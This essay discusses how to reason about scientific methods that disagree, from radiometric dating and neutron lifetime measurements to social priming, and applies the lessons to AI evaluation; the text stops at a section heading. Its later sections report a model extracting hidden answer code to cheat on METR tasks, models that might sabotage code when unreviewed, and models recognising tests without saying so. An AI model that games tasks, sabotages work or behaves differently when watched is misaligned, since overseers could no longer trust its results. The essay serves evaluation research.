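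Their other argument, that an explanation can only be accurate if it claims something definite, doesn't have this problem. A bare list of words leaves unclear whether the words are supposed to be sufficient or necessary. Researchers who compare two methods can avoid much confusion by first writing out each method's claim as a full sentence. For example, "the model would still call the review positive if it read only 'brilliant'" and "the model would be less positive without 'not'" don't look contradictory.

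### A wrong reference value in geology

Geologists had another type of disagreement, in which two methods had nearly the same target but one relied on a slightly wrong reference value. Bokulich's *Calibration, Coherence, and Consilience in Radiometric Measures of Geologic Time* describes how they found the error.

Both methods use radioactive decay as a clock. The basic equation is

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + D/P)

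where t is the time since the clock started, P is the amount of the radioactive isotope that remains, D is the amount of its decay product, and λ is the decay constant, which expresses how quickly the isotope decays. Uranium-lead dating applies this to crystals of zircon, which take in uranium as they form but keep out lead. Argon-argon dating uses potassium, which slowly decays into argon gas. A volcanic eruption lets the old gas escape and so resets the clock.

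In the 1990s, geologists used both methods to date the Permian mass extinction, the worst in Earth's history, and the start of the huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia that may have caused it.

| Event | Argon-argon (million years ago) | Uranium-lead (million years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass extinction | 250.0 ± 0.2 | 251.4 ± 0.3 |
| Start of the Siberian eruptions | 250.0 ± 0.3 | 251.3 ± 0.2 |

The methods agreed that the two events happened at about the same time but disagreed on the date. Noise was unlikely to be the cause, because the gap for the extinction was 1.4 million years, about four times the combined uncertainty of √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 million years. Bokulich says the methods generally differ by about 1%, though the difference was just over half that for these two events.

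A small part of the gap arose because the two methods date different events. Zircons can start to form tens or hundreds of thousands of years before an eruption, while the argon clock starts at the eruption. Even a delay of 200,000 years would explain only a seventh of the 1.4-million-year gap.

Argon dates were consistently younger than uranium-lead dates, as one would expect if something common to all argon dates was wrong. The two main candidates for the cause of the remaining disagreement were the decay constant of potassium, which geologists knew less precisely than those of uranium, and the age of a reference mineral.

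Argon-argon dating needs the reference mineral because laboratories don't measure the potassium directly. They put the sample in a nuclear reactor, which turns some of its potassium into another isotope of argon, argon-39, and then measure the ratio R of the argon from natural decay to the argon-39. The age is

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + J R)

where J depends on the conditions in the reactor. J is hard to measure, so the laboratories irradiate a mineral of known age alongside the sample and work backwards to find it. If the mineral is 1% older than they think, their dates come out roughly 1% too young. Different laboratories will still agree with one another, provided that they all use the same reference age.

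#### How they corrected it

The most widely used reference mineral was sanidine from the Fish Canyon Tuff, rock left by an eruption in Colorado about 28 million years ago. Geologists could have dated zircons from the same rock with the uranium-lead method and given the sanidine that age. This would have brought the two methods' dates closer together, but only by making one method depend on the other.

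Kuiper, Deino and colleagues, in *Synchronizing Rock Clocks of Earth History* (2008), used astronomy instead. Regular changes in the Earth's orbit affect the climate and leave bands in sediments, which geologists can match to calculations of past orbits. Some banded sediments in Morocco contain layers of volcanic ash with sanidine. The bands gave the age of the ash, and the researchers used its sanidine to date the Fish Canyon mineral. Their result was 28.201 ± 0.046 million years, older than the previous value. The work reduced the absolute uncertainty of argon-argon dating from about 2.5% to 0.25%.

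Another group had already recalculated the decay constant of potassium from existing measurements. The compilers of the 2012 geological time scale adopted both corrections, which made its argon dates 0.64% older, a shift of 1.6 million years at 250 million years. The corrections contributed to a wider revision that moved a quarter of the boundaries on the time scale, almost half of them by more than 4 million years. The two corrections reduced the gap between the two methods considerably but didn't close it.

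#### Testing agreement and forcing it

Bokulich uses this history to distinguish two activities that other philosophers have run together. *Coherence testing* means comparing methods to see whether their results agree. It only collects information. *Calibration*, in her sense, is the decision to revise a method in the light of that information. (This is broader than testing a method on known cases, though the two often go together.) A failed coherence test doesn't dictate the decision, because researchers have at least four options:

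- adjust one method until it matches the other, which geologists call *intercalibration*
- correct one or both methods using evidence from elsewhere
- revise a background assumption, as archaeologists did when they found that the amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere had varied over time
- change nothing, if the methods turn out to measure different things

Intercalibration lets a less accurate method benefit from the precision of a better one, and some geologists have defended tying argon dates to uranium-lead dates for this reason. But the methods can then no longer confirm each other by agreeing. If uranium-lead dates had a systematic error, the argon dates would have the same error, and the two would agree on the wrong age.

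The loss of evidence affects only the methods used in the correction. Agreement between argon dates and the Moroccan sediments was no longer evidence for either, but argon and uranium-lead dates could still be used to check each other, though they were not completely independent. According to Bokulich, the geologists chose the new decay constant and reference age partly because that combination gave the best available agreement with uranium-lead dates. Some of the improved agreement may therefore come from that choice, but probably not most of it, since neither value was derived by fitting argon dates to uranium-lead dates.

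When two scoring methods disagree, AI researchers can adjust one to match the other or correct each separately. Suppose a team rewrites the Sonnet classifier's instructions until its rate for sycophancy hints rises from 53.9% to the pipeline's 97.3%. The two rates then match only because of the rewriting, so the match is not evidence that either is accurate. The team could instead have people label 200 cases by a written definition, correct each classifier separately against half of them, and then compare the classifiers on new cases. Agreement would then be evidence that both are accurate, though weaker evidence than it would be without the common labels, because a mistake in the definition would affect both classifiers.

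Corrections also make old results hard to compare with new ones. Two argon dates for the same moment in the Cambrian period can differ by more than 3 million years if one was calculated before the 2012 revision and the other after it. Bokulich cites Fowler, who recalculated 200 older dates from the Cretaceous period and found that the corrections could reverse some conclusions about the evolution of dinosaurs. An evaluation team has the same problem if it changes a judge's instructions halfway through evaluating a series of models. It can avoid this by keeping the original transcripts and rescoring them all with the new instructions.

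## Reporting and acting on results that still disagree

Geologists reduced the gap between their two dating methods because they found inaccurate values that contributed to it. Measurements of how long a free neutron lives also disagree by about 1%, but nobody has found the cause. Physicists still have to publish a lifetime, and cosmologists have to use one to calculate which elements formed in the early universe.

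### Two ways to time a neutron

A neutron outside an atomic nucleus decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino after about 880 seconds on average. In the *beam method*, physicists send neutrons through a trap that catches the protons. If the trap contains N neutrons at any moment and the mean lifetime is τ, then N/τ of them decay each second, so 880,000 neutrons should produce about 1,000 protons a second. In the *bottle method*, physicists store very slow neutrons and count how many are left after different times t, which should follow

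N(t) = N₀ e^(−t/τ)

Representatives of all the running experiments met in Switzerland in September 2025 to discuss the two sets of results. CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026) gives the average neutron lifetime as 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds for beams and 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds for bottles that hold the neutrons with magnetic fields. The difference is 10.3 seconds, with a standard error of √(2.0² + 0.3²) = 2.02 seconds, so the averages are 5.1 standard errors apart.

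Each method has an obvious way to go wrong, and either fault would produce a gap in this direction. If the beam experiments missed 1% of the protons, the lifetime they measured would be about 9 seconds too long. If the bottles lost neutrons in some way other than decay, the lifetime they measured would be too short. A loss that took an average of 21 hours to remove a neutron would explain the whole gap.

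Both methods could also be right. The beam experiments count only decays that produce a proton, while the bottles count every neutron that disappears. If about 1% of neutrons decayed into something the beam experiments can't detect, the methods would be measuring different things. Silagadze (2026), in *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays*, reviews several proposals of this kind, including decay into dark matter and conversion into "mirror" neutrons that hardly interact with ordinary matter. He finds that none has convincing support and considers the puzzle open. Dumé (2026), in *No show again for mirror neutrons*, reports another unsuccessful search for mirror neutrons.

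Physicists have also checked for ordinary faults. Stray hydrogen in the proton trap could give protons an electron, cancelling the charge that holds them and letting them escape. According to EIN Presswire's *Spotlight*, a team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology re-examined its data and found that any such effect on the lifetime would be negligible.

#### What newer results add

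The most informative recent result comes from a beam experiment that agrees with the bottle experiments. Fuwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2024), in *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC*, counted electrons instead of protons and obtained 877.2 seconds, with a statistical error of 1.7 seconds and a systematic error of about 4. That is 2.3σ below the average of the proton-counting beam experiments. If neutrons had an invisible way to decay, counting electrons should also have given the longer lifetime, so the result is some evidence against that explanation. It also gives some reason to doubt the proton counting, though this experiment also counts neutrons differently from the earlier ones.

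But the Japanese experiment's four sets of data, taken under different conditions, disagree with each other by more than their errors allow (χ² = 15.8 with 3 degrees of freedom, which would happen by chance about once in 800 times). Two of the sets averaged 870.9 and 884.8 seconds, which are further apart than the beam and bottle averages. Fuwa and colleagues have not found the cause. Enlarging the statistical error to cover this disagreement would reduce the tension with the proton-counting beams from 2.3σ to about 1.8σ.

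Cosmology gives a less precise check. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) infers a neutron lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds from the amount of helium that formed in the early universe, assuming that the standard theory of how the first nuclei formed is correct. This value agrees with the bottle measurements and is 2.4σ below the result from beam experiments that count protons. The Standard Model of particle physics also links the neutron's lifetime to its axial coupling, and Silagadze notes that the most precise value of the coupling fits the bottle measurements better. Most of the outside evidence therefore favours the bottle results, but none of it identifies a fault in the beam experiments.

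### Three ways to combine the results

The *weighted mean* gives each result x a weight of 1/s², where s is its standard error:

x̄ = Σ(x/s²) / Σ(1/s²), with a standard error of 1/√Σ(1/s²)

The beam result has a weight of 1/2.0² = 0.25 and the bottle result 1/0.3² = 11.1. The weighted mean is 878.0 ± 0.3 seconds, almost exactly the bottle value, because the bottle result has 98% of the weight. This formula assumes that the stated errors are right and independent, but a gap of 5.1σ would hardly ever occur if they were.

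Physicists often enlarge the error by the *Birge ratio*, which compares the actual scatter of n results with the scatter that their errors imply:

R = √[Σ((x − x̄)²/s²) / (n − 1)]

R is 5.1 here, which with only two results always equals the gap between them divided by that gap's standard error. The combined value becomes 878.0 ± 1.5 seconds. Enlarging the error this way assumes that every experiment underestimated its error by the same factor, so the real errors would be about 10 seconds for the beams and 1.5 for the bottles. The mean stays the same because multiplying all the errors by 5.1 doesn't change the relative weights. If the beams are right, the combined value is still wrong by nearly seven times its enlarged error.

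A third approach, common in medical meta-analysis, gives each method an unknown offset of its own. It estimates the variance of these offsets, b², from the disagreement that the stated errors can't explain. For two methods,

b² = [(x₁ − x₂)² − s₁² − s₂²] / 2 = (106.1 − 4.0 − 0.1) / 2 = 51

The weights are then 1/(s² + b²), or 1/55 for the beams and 1/51.1 for the bottles. They are nearly equal because an offset of about 7 seconds is much larger than either stated error. The weighted mean is 882.8 ± 5.1 seconds, assuming that the offsets are independent and average out to zero over all the methods physicists might have used. Two methods are too few to check that assumption. They also determine b² poorly, and a 95% interval that allowed for this would extend about 65 seconds either side of the mean, too wide to be useful for physics.

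#### What counts as one method?

The last approach also depends on how one groups the experiments. Wietfeldt's slides for the 2025 workshop, *Neutron Lifetime Discrepancies*, separate bottles with material walls, which give an average lifetime of 880.1 ± 0.48 seconds, from magnetic bottles, which give 877.84 ± 0.29 seconds. These two averages are 4.0σ apart. Walls that absorbed neutrons unnoticed would make the measured lifetime too short, but the material bottles give the longer one, so some groups may have corrected too much for the walls.

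| Rule | Beams and magnetic bottles | With material bottles as a third method |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 878.0 ± 0.3 | 878.6 ± 0.2 |
| Birge ratio | 878.0 ± 1.5 | 878.6 ± 1.1 |
| Between-method variance | 882.8 ± 5.1 | 881.1 ± 1.5 |

In the last row, treating the material bottles as a separate method reduces the error by a factor of more than three. Some of that improvement would be spurious if the two kinds of bottle shared a fault. As Stegenga and Menon point out, methods can differ in many ways without having independent errors.

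None of the rules can identify which method is wrong, because they use only the values and the stated errors. The weighted mean gives more weight to results with smaller stated errors. If the stated errors had been ±0.3 seconds for the beam experiments and ±2.0 seconds for the bottle experiments, the mean would have been 887.9 seconds. But a team can state a small error because it has overlooked a large source of error. Wietfeldt observes that most experiments underestimate their systematic errors, sometimes by a lot, and considers this the main problem with the neutron lifetime.

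#### A precise average that moved

The Particle Data Group, which publishes the reference values that physicists use, has faced this problem for years. Particle Data Group (2010) gave the neutron lifetime as 885.7 ± 0.8 seconds and left a bottle result of 878.5 out of the average. Particle Data Group (2017) gave an average of 880.2 ± 1.0, which was lower by 6.9 times the old standard error. *n MEAN LIFE*, the group's current listing, gives 878.3 ± 0.4, very close to the result it had left out.

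Part of the change came from groups revising their own work. Physicists reanalysed one bottle experiment from 1989 and lowered its estimate of the neutron lifetime from 887.6 to 882.5 seconds. Another bottle estimate fell from 885.4 to 881.6 seconds, and a researcher withdrew a third, of 888.4 seconds. In 2010, most of the bottle results in the average agreed with the beam results, but that agreement was misleading if the revisions were right.

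When corrections all move results towards a newly favoured value, the researchers may have stopped looking for errors once they reached it. To guard against this, Wietfeldt recommends hiding the result during analysis with a random offset that covers the full 10 seconds in dispute. Fuwa and colleagues did this by changing one input by a secret amount of up to 10%, which could shift the neutron lifetime by almost 90 seconds, until they had finalised their method. AI researchers could similarly have a colleague add a secret offset to one method's scores and remove it only once the thresholds and exclusions are final.

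The Particle Data Group now leaves beam measurements out of its average for the neutron lifetime, so someone who copied only 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds would not learn of the dispute. But the same page lists the excluded results, refers readers to a discussion of the disagreement and gives the average with the best beam result included (878.6 ± 0.6 seconds). This is a reasonable way to serve both readers who need one number and those who need to know how far to trust it.

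### Does seeking agreement still help?

Stegenga thinks robustness cannot tell scientists what to believe in cases like this. He calls it "worse than useless" when methods conflict, because using several methods created the problem. In his terms, conflicting results are *inconsistent* if one supports a claim and another supports its denial, and *incongruous* if they come in such different terms that researchers need further assumptions to compare them. The neutron results are only inconsistent, since both are in seconds, whereas a probe score and a rate of harmful answers are also incongruous.

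In Stegenga's influenza example, health officials had to choose masks for a pandemic while the evidence on transmission conflicted. Surgical masks are enough if the virus spreads by contact, but if it travels through the air, health workers need expensive, individually fitted masks. The UK guideline appealed to the "balance of evidence", but Stegenga points out that it did not explain how the evidence was weighed.

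Drawing on clinical research, Spencer Hey responds in *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) that robustness has an important role as an aim of inquiry. Work on the neutron lifetime supports his view. Because beam and bottle measurements disagree, physicists know which experiments are worth doing, and the most useful ones change some steps of a method while keeping others. The Japanese experiment kept the beam but changed what it counted. *A perfect crystal neutron loop cavity* (2026) proposes storing neutrons and counting the survivors, as in a bottle, but using neutrons about as energetic as those in the beam experiments. If that gave the beam value, the neutrons' energy might explain the disagreement.

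Hey and Stegenga are mostly answering different questions. Agreement can be a good goal for future experiments without helping someone who has to choose a value, or a mask, today. Stegenga accepts that scientists should gather different kinds of evidence, but thinks they hardly need philosophers to tell them so. I think most experimenters would reply that he underrates the advice, because choosing which step to change is much harder than adding another method.

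Research on past climates offers a reason to leave conflicting records separate. Scientists estimate ancient temperatures from tree rings, sediments, fossil leaves and other traces, called proxies. They calibrate each proxy against modern thermometer readings but generally don't adjust the proxies to match one another. Watkins (2024) argues in *Paleoclimate Proxies and the Benefits of Disunity* that this keeps the proxies more independent, so their agreement remains evidence, and prevents an error of unknown size in one from spreading to the others.

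Watkins does not claim that these benefits outweigh the drawbacks, or that the scientists intended them. In one exception she discusses, researchers suggested adjusting plant and mammal records of rainfall to each other because some of the mammals have no close living equivalents to calibrate against.

She extends the argument to poor record-keeping, reasoning that errors spread less easily when data is hard for others to reuse. This is less convincing, because missing records also prevent people from tracing a disagreement to its cause. Evaluation teams would do better to keep their scores separate but publish the transcripts, prompts and settings behind them.

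### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published separate values for the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it tested the model in June 2026. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR often detected cheating, at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

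| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Averaging the three estimates would be meaningless, because they come from the same runs and measure different things. Counting cheating as success measures what the model achieved by any means, while counting it as failure measures only what it achieved within the rules, although it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had tried. Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower limit, because undetected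 cheating counted as success.

Publishing all three values lets readers choose the one that fits their purpose. Similarly, the rates for faithful reasoning, which ranged from 69.7% to 82.6%, are more useful when reported with each classifier's definition.

METR reached a conclusion about Sol's risk without a settled time horizon. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise puts Sol below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. But the other benchmark scores came from OpenAI, so the two conclusions are not independent.

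### Behaviour or internal evidence?

The choice is harder when a model behaves well in tests but a probe or circuit suggests something worse. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that researchers should start from behaviour in many contexts and use internal methods within that framework.

Their main reason is that internal evidence often fits several descriptions. A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be detecting truth, or it might be detecting what experts widely believe. It also can't easily show whether the model believes a statement or merely accepts it for some purpose, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent. Belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same in different settings, while acceptance can change with the stakes. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the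 stakes and see how the model responds.

Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark with a weak electric field. Researchers had mapped how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, but they realised only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces signals that cover only a small area. When researchers applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. The equivalent for a language model is to vary the prompts, tools, earlier conversation and system instructions.

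Lee and colleagues defend internal evidence by arguing that two models can behave identically while one reasons soundly and the other relies on a shortcut. For instance, models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored well on popular datasets partly because they could often guess the answer from only one of the sentences, which ordinary scores did not reveal. They hope internal methods could find such flaws without people having to guess what to test for.

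The example also partly supports Friedman and Duede, because researchers exposed the shortcut with a behavioural test in which they removed a sentence. Lee and colleagues hold that claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but they concede that many current methods fall short of these standards. In one case they cite, a feature that appeared to represent refusal in chat conversations failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

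However, testing behaviour in more contexts may not help if a model recognises tests, because it could behave well in all of them. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behaviour may change when a model detects observation, but they leave open how to design tests that allow for this. In its report, METR treats Sol's visible misbehaviour as partly reassuring because OpenAI caught and reported it. METR warns that much less visible misbehaviour in a future model could mean that the model had learned to hide it, and that a standard evaluation before release can't rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

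Behaviour should therefore carry more weight when the tests resemble real use and the model has no apparent reason to act differently in them, as when measuring a chatbot's rate of arithmetic mistakes. Internal evidence matters more for hazards that a model might conceal or that would appear only in rare conditions, but it should lead to a specific, testable prediction. If a probe suggests that a coding model would insert a flaw when nobody reviews its work, researchers can give it convincing tasks that appear to go unreviewed and check the code for the flaw.

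### Acting before the disagreement is settled

Suppose a company must decide whether to release that coding model and initially puts the chance that the model would sabotage code at 1%. The model passes a behavioural test that catches 60% of such models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A probe then flags it. Like the method in the earlier worked example, the probe flags 90% of planted models and 15% of clean ones.

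A pass is 0.40/0.95 = 0.42 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and a flag is again 6 times as likely. If the two methods' errors are independent, the odds of sabotage become

(1/99) × 0.42 × 6 = 0.026

which is a probability of 2.5%. The flag is therefore almost certainly a false alarm.

Whether to hold the model back depends on the costs as well. Let C_miss be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and C_alarm the cost of holding back a safe one, and suppose that the right decision costs nothing. Holding has the lower expected cost if the probability of danger exceeds

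C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 1/101, or 1.0%. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

| Evidence | Probability of sabotage | Miss 100 times as costly | Miss 20 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the behavioural test | 0.4% | Release | Release |
| Passes, but the probe flags it | 2.5% | Hold | Release |
| The same, with an even chance that the probe is worthless | 1.5% | Hold | Release |

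In the last row, the company thinks the probe is as likely as not to be worthless, and a worthless probe flags 15% of all models, dangerous or not. The overall chance of a flag is then 52.5% for a dangerous model and 15% for a safe one, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by only 3.5. That is still enough to justify holding the model when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

Two companies could also agree on every probability in the table and still make opposite decisions, because they disagree about how bad each outcome would be. Neither decision is evidence about whether the probe works. The record should give the two results separately, then the assumed probabilities and the assumed severity of each outcome, and then the decision, so that nobody later cites the delay as proof that the probe detected sabotage.

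The calculation depends on the probe's multiplier, which is still uncertain: the calibration on 20 planted and 20 clean models gave a range of about 2 to 17. At 2, the probability of sabotage would be 0.8%, and the company should release the model even with the higher cost of a miss. At 17, it would be 6.7%, and the company should hold the model at either cost. Testing the probe on more clean models or giving the coding model realistic tasks without review could therefore change the decision. If the company holds the model back but does neither, it will delay the release without learning whether the flag was right.

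## Judging an explanation offered after a disagreement

Suppose the probe flags the coding model again, and an engineer says the odd wording of the test prompts caused it. The engineer may well be right, but someone could give a similar explanation for any flag, and a team that always accepts such explanations will never find out that one of its methods doesn't work.

### Auxiliary assumptions

The physicist Pierre Duhem described the underlying problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). No hypothesis predicts a result by itself. It needs *auxiliary assumptions* about the instruments, the conditions and whatever else could affect the outcome. If H is the hypothesis, A the auxiliary assumptions and O the predicted result, then

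(H and A) → O

If a hypothesis and a set of assumptions together predict a result that doesn't occur, at least one of them is false, but logic can't settle which. When a probe for deception disagrees with a judge model, for example, the hypothesis might be that the probe detects deception. The assumptions would then include that the judge read the whole transcript, that both methods examined the same version of the model, and that both define deception in the same way.

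Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravitation and gave up the assumption that no other planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the extra planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed a planet closer to the Sun to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades without success. The fault this time was in Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without an extra planet. Both of Le Verrier's explanations were respectable when he proposed them, because astronomers could check each one by looking for a planet in a predicted place.

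In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper argued that scientists may change an auxiliary assumption only if the change makes the whole theory easier to refute. In 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of changes rather than a single one, since even a good theory has runs of bad results. A series is *progressive* if the changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if each change only accommodates the latest failure. But Lakatos allowed that a degenerating series might recover, so his standard doesn't determine when to give up on a method.

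### The cost of explaining every disagreement

Suppose a valid method agrees with a certain second method 80% of the time and an invalid one agrees with it 30% of the time. The odds that the method is valid start even. Each agreement multiplies them by 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 and each disagreement by 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. Ten independent comparisons produce three agreements and seven disagreements, so the odds become

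(0.8/0.3)³ × (0.2/0.7)⁷ = 0.0029

which is a probability of about 0.3%. If the researcher explains away some of the disagreements and drops them from the calculation, the answer changes quickly.

| Disagreements explained away | Probability that the method is valid |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 6 | 84% |
| 7 | 95% |

An invalid method should produce three agreements in ten comparisons on average, so a researcher who explains away every disagreement will typically end up 95% sure that the method works. Collecting more data makes this worse, because after 30 agreements in 100 comparisons the researcher would be practically certain.

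The 95% also depends on a mistake. Suppose the explanation is that the second method is worthless and agrees with any method 30% of the time, whether or not that method is valid. Then the three agreements aren't evidence of validity either, so even a researcher who was sure of this explanation should return to 50%, not 95%. If the explanation had only a 10% chance of being true before the comparison, the odds become 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0029 = 0.103, a probability of 9%. That is well above 0.3%, so the explanation should get some weight, but only as much as its prior plausibility supports.

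### Four tests for an explanation

An explanation offered after a disagreement can be judged by whether it predicts something new. For example, if a judge model disagreed with a probe because the judge read only the start of each transcript, the two should agree on short transcripts that nobody has compared yet.

**Can someone check the explanation without the disputed method?** If the explanation is that the judge received only part of the text, a log of how much it received could test that. It isn't enough that the probe's scores look more sensible once the researcher assumes the judge was wrong.

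**Would the explanation also discount results that agree?** Suppose six of the ten comparisons used long transcripts, and five of those six were disagreements. If the judge can't handle long transcripts, all six should be excluded, including the one agreement. That leaves two agreements and two disagreements, and the probability that the probe is valid is 37%. Excluding only the five disagreements would give 61%.

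An explanation that attributes a disagreement to a method's limits should narrow the method's stated scope. If a probe fails in Spanish because its training data were in English, it should be described as working in English, and nobody should use it to clear a model that talks to customers in Spanish.

In research on self-report, some explanations for a disagreement have been tested and have failed. Language models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly, which may be because the questionnaires were written for people. If so, a questionnaire written for language models should do better. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the models answered 300 items about things that language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody requested. The average correlation with human ratings of their behaviour was still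 only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings couldn't explain this either, since correcting for it left the correlations for four of the five traits near zero. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

Another possible explanation is that researchers ask the question in the wrong way. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared several forms of question. Models' answers had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour when they were asked directly, and 0.22 when they chose between two situations. Asking about AI assistants in general gave 0.16, so even the 0.22 may reflect what models know about assistants rather than about themselves. Because all these reasonable explanations failed, the poor correlation is now stronger evidence against self-report than before.

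### Lead loss in uranium-lead dating

Geologists have an explanation that passes all four tests. A zircon crystal contains two clocks, because uranium-238 decays into lead-206 and uranium-235 decays much faster into lead-207. If the crystal has kept all its lead, both clocks give the same age. If they disagree, one possible explanation is that some of the lead has leaked out.

Suppose a crystal formed 1,000 million years ago and recently lost 20% of its lead. The loss removes the same share of both isotopes, because they are chemically almost identical. Each clock then gives an age of

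t = (1/λ) ln[1 + 0.8(e^(1000λ) − 1)]

where t is in millions of years and λ is the decay constant, 0.000155 for uranium-238 and 0.000985 for uranium-235. The ages are about 812 and 864 million years.

| Lead lost | Lead-206 / uranium-238 | Lead-207 / uranium-235 | Age from uranium-238 | Age from uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 1.677 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.134 | 1.342 | 812 | 864 |
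| 40% | 0.101 | 1.006 | 618 | 707 |

The second ratio is ten times the first in every row. If a geologist plots one ratio against the other, crystals of this age that recently lost different amounts of lead should all fall on one straight line through zero. The line meets the concordia, the curve for undisturbed crystals, at 1,000 million years, so the geologist can use the explanation to recover the true age from crystals that all give wrong ones. The explanation is also testable, because a few crystals well off the line would refute it.

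Geologists can also check this explanation with a chemical treatment, described by Bokulich, that removes the damaged crystal from which lead has leaked. If leakage caused the disagreement, the two clocks should give the same age for what is left. Geologists have since made the treatment part of the dating procedure, which restricts the method to crystals, or parts of crystals, that have stayed closed.

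Researchers who explain a disagreement by lead loss must also reject some agreements. A zircon from the time of the Permian extinction that had lost about 0.6% of its lead would have matched the original argon date perfectly, but only by accident.

A straight line doesn't always prove that lead escaped, because crystals with an old core and newer growth around it can also fall on one. Lead loss makes a rock look too young, and old crystals that survive in new magma make it look too old, so a researcher could use one or the other to explain away almost any date. Bokulich reports that, over 14 years, uranium-lead dating of one section of rock in China gave four ages for the Permian-Triassic boundary, none of which overlapped.

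Geologists interpret scattered dates differently. Those who mainly suspect lead loss, old crystals and measurement error average the largest consistent group of dates, while those who think the crystals grew long before the eruption rely on the youngest dates. Both choices are legitimate, but a team that chose between them after seeing which one matched an argon date would learn nothing from the match. Bokulich requires the source of a discrepancy to be physically robust and not ad hoc, a condition borrowed from the philosopher George Smith, who studied how astronomers dealt with discrepancies in Newton's theory.

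### Hidden moderators in social priming

In 1996 the psychologist John Bargh and his colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after making sentences from words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo". This was an early demonstration of social priming, in which a cue changes a person's behaviour without them noticing. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to replicate the result in 2012. According to Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros, Bargh replied that small but crucial differences in procedure might explain the failure, and that running such experiments takes tacit knowledge.

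A *moderator* is a condition that switches an effect on or off. Moderators are often real, and Doyen's group proposed one too. They suggested that people had walked more slowly only when the experimenters knew which group each person was in. Because this explanation names the condition, anyone can test it by not telling the experimenters who is in which group. Bargh's small differences were much harder to test, because any new failure could come from a difference nobody had yet identified.

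His explanation also does badly on the third test. Bargh cited other published replications as evidence that priming was real. If tiny changes in procedure can remove the effect, someone has to explain why those replications succeeded despite their own differences in procedure. Claims about the scope of priming would also have to shrink. Priming became famous because it suggested that unnoticed cues drive much of everyday behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with an effect that a competent laboratory can miss.

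*Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on Replication Index, a blog critical of the field, argues that appeals to moderators had obscured failures for years. In 1998, for instance, researchers found a small, statistically nonsignificant effect of age-related words. They presented the effect's disappearance as a condition for a new effect in the opposite direction. By 2012 there were 15 published tests of priming with old age. The blog calculates that they were compatible with true effects anywhere from −0.1 to 1.0 standard deviations, so Doyen's null result did not contradict them and needed no special explanation.

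The same blog's *Experimental Social Psychology is Not a True Science* (2026) cites an estimate by Sotola that priming studies had an average 12.4% chance of finding a significant result. Yet about 76% of the published results were significant. Unpublished failures are a likely reason for the gap. The blog acknowledges that this doesn't rule out priming effects. Albarracin and Dai (2021), in *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts*, likewise describe the studies that failed to replicate as underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effect reliably. That is a fair defence of priming in general, but it means conceding that the original studies are not good evidence for it.

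### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in ordinary use. Researchers usually measure it by having a judge model search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. The newer model could be noticing tests without saying so, or the question itself may have prompted the recognition, so the answer can't show what the model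 had recognised earlier.

#### Probes that succeed where answers fail

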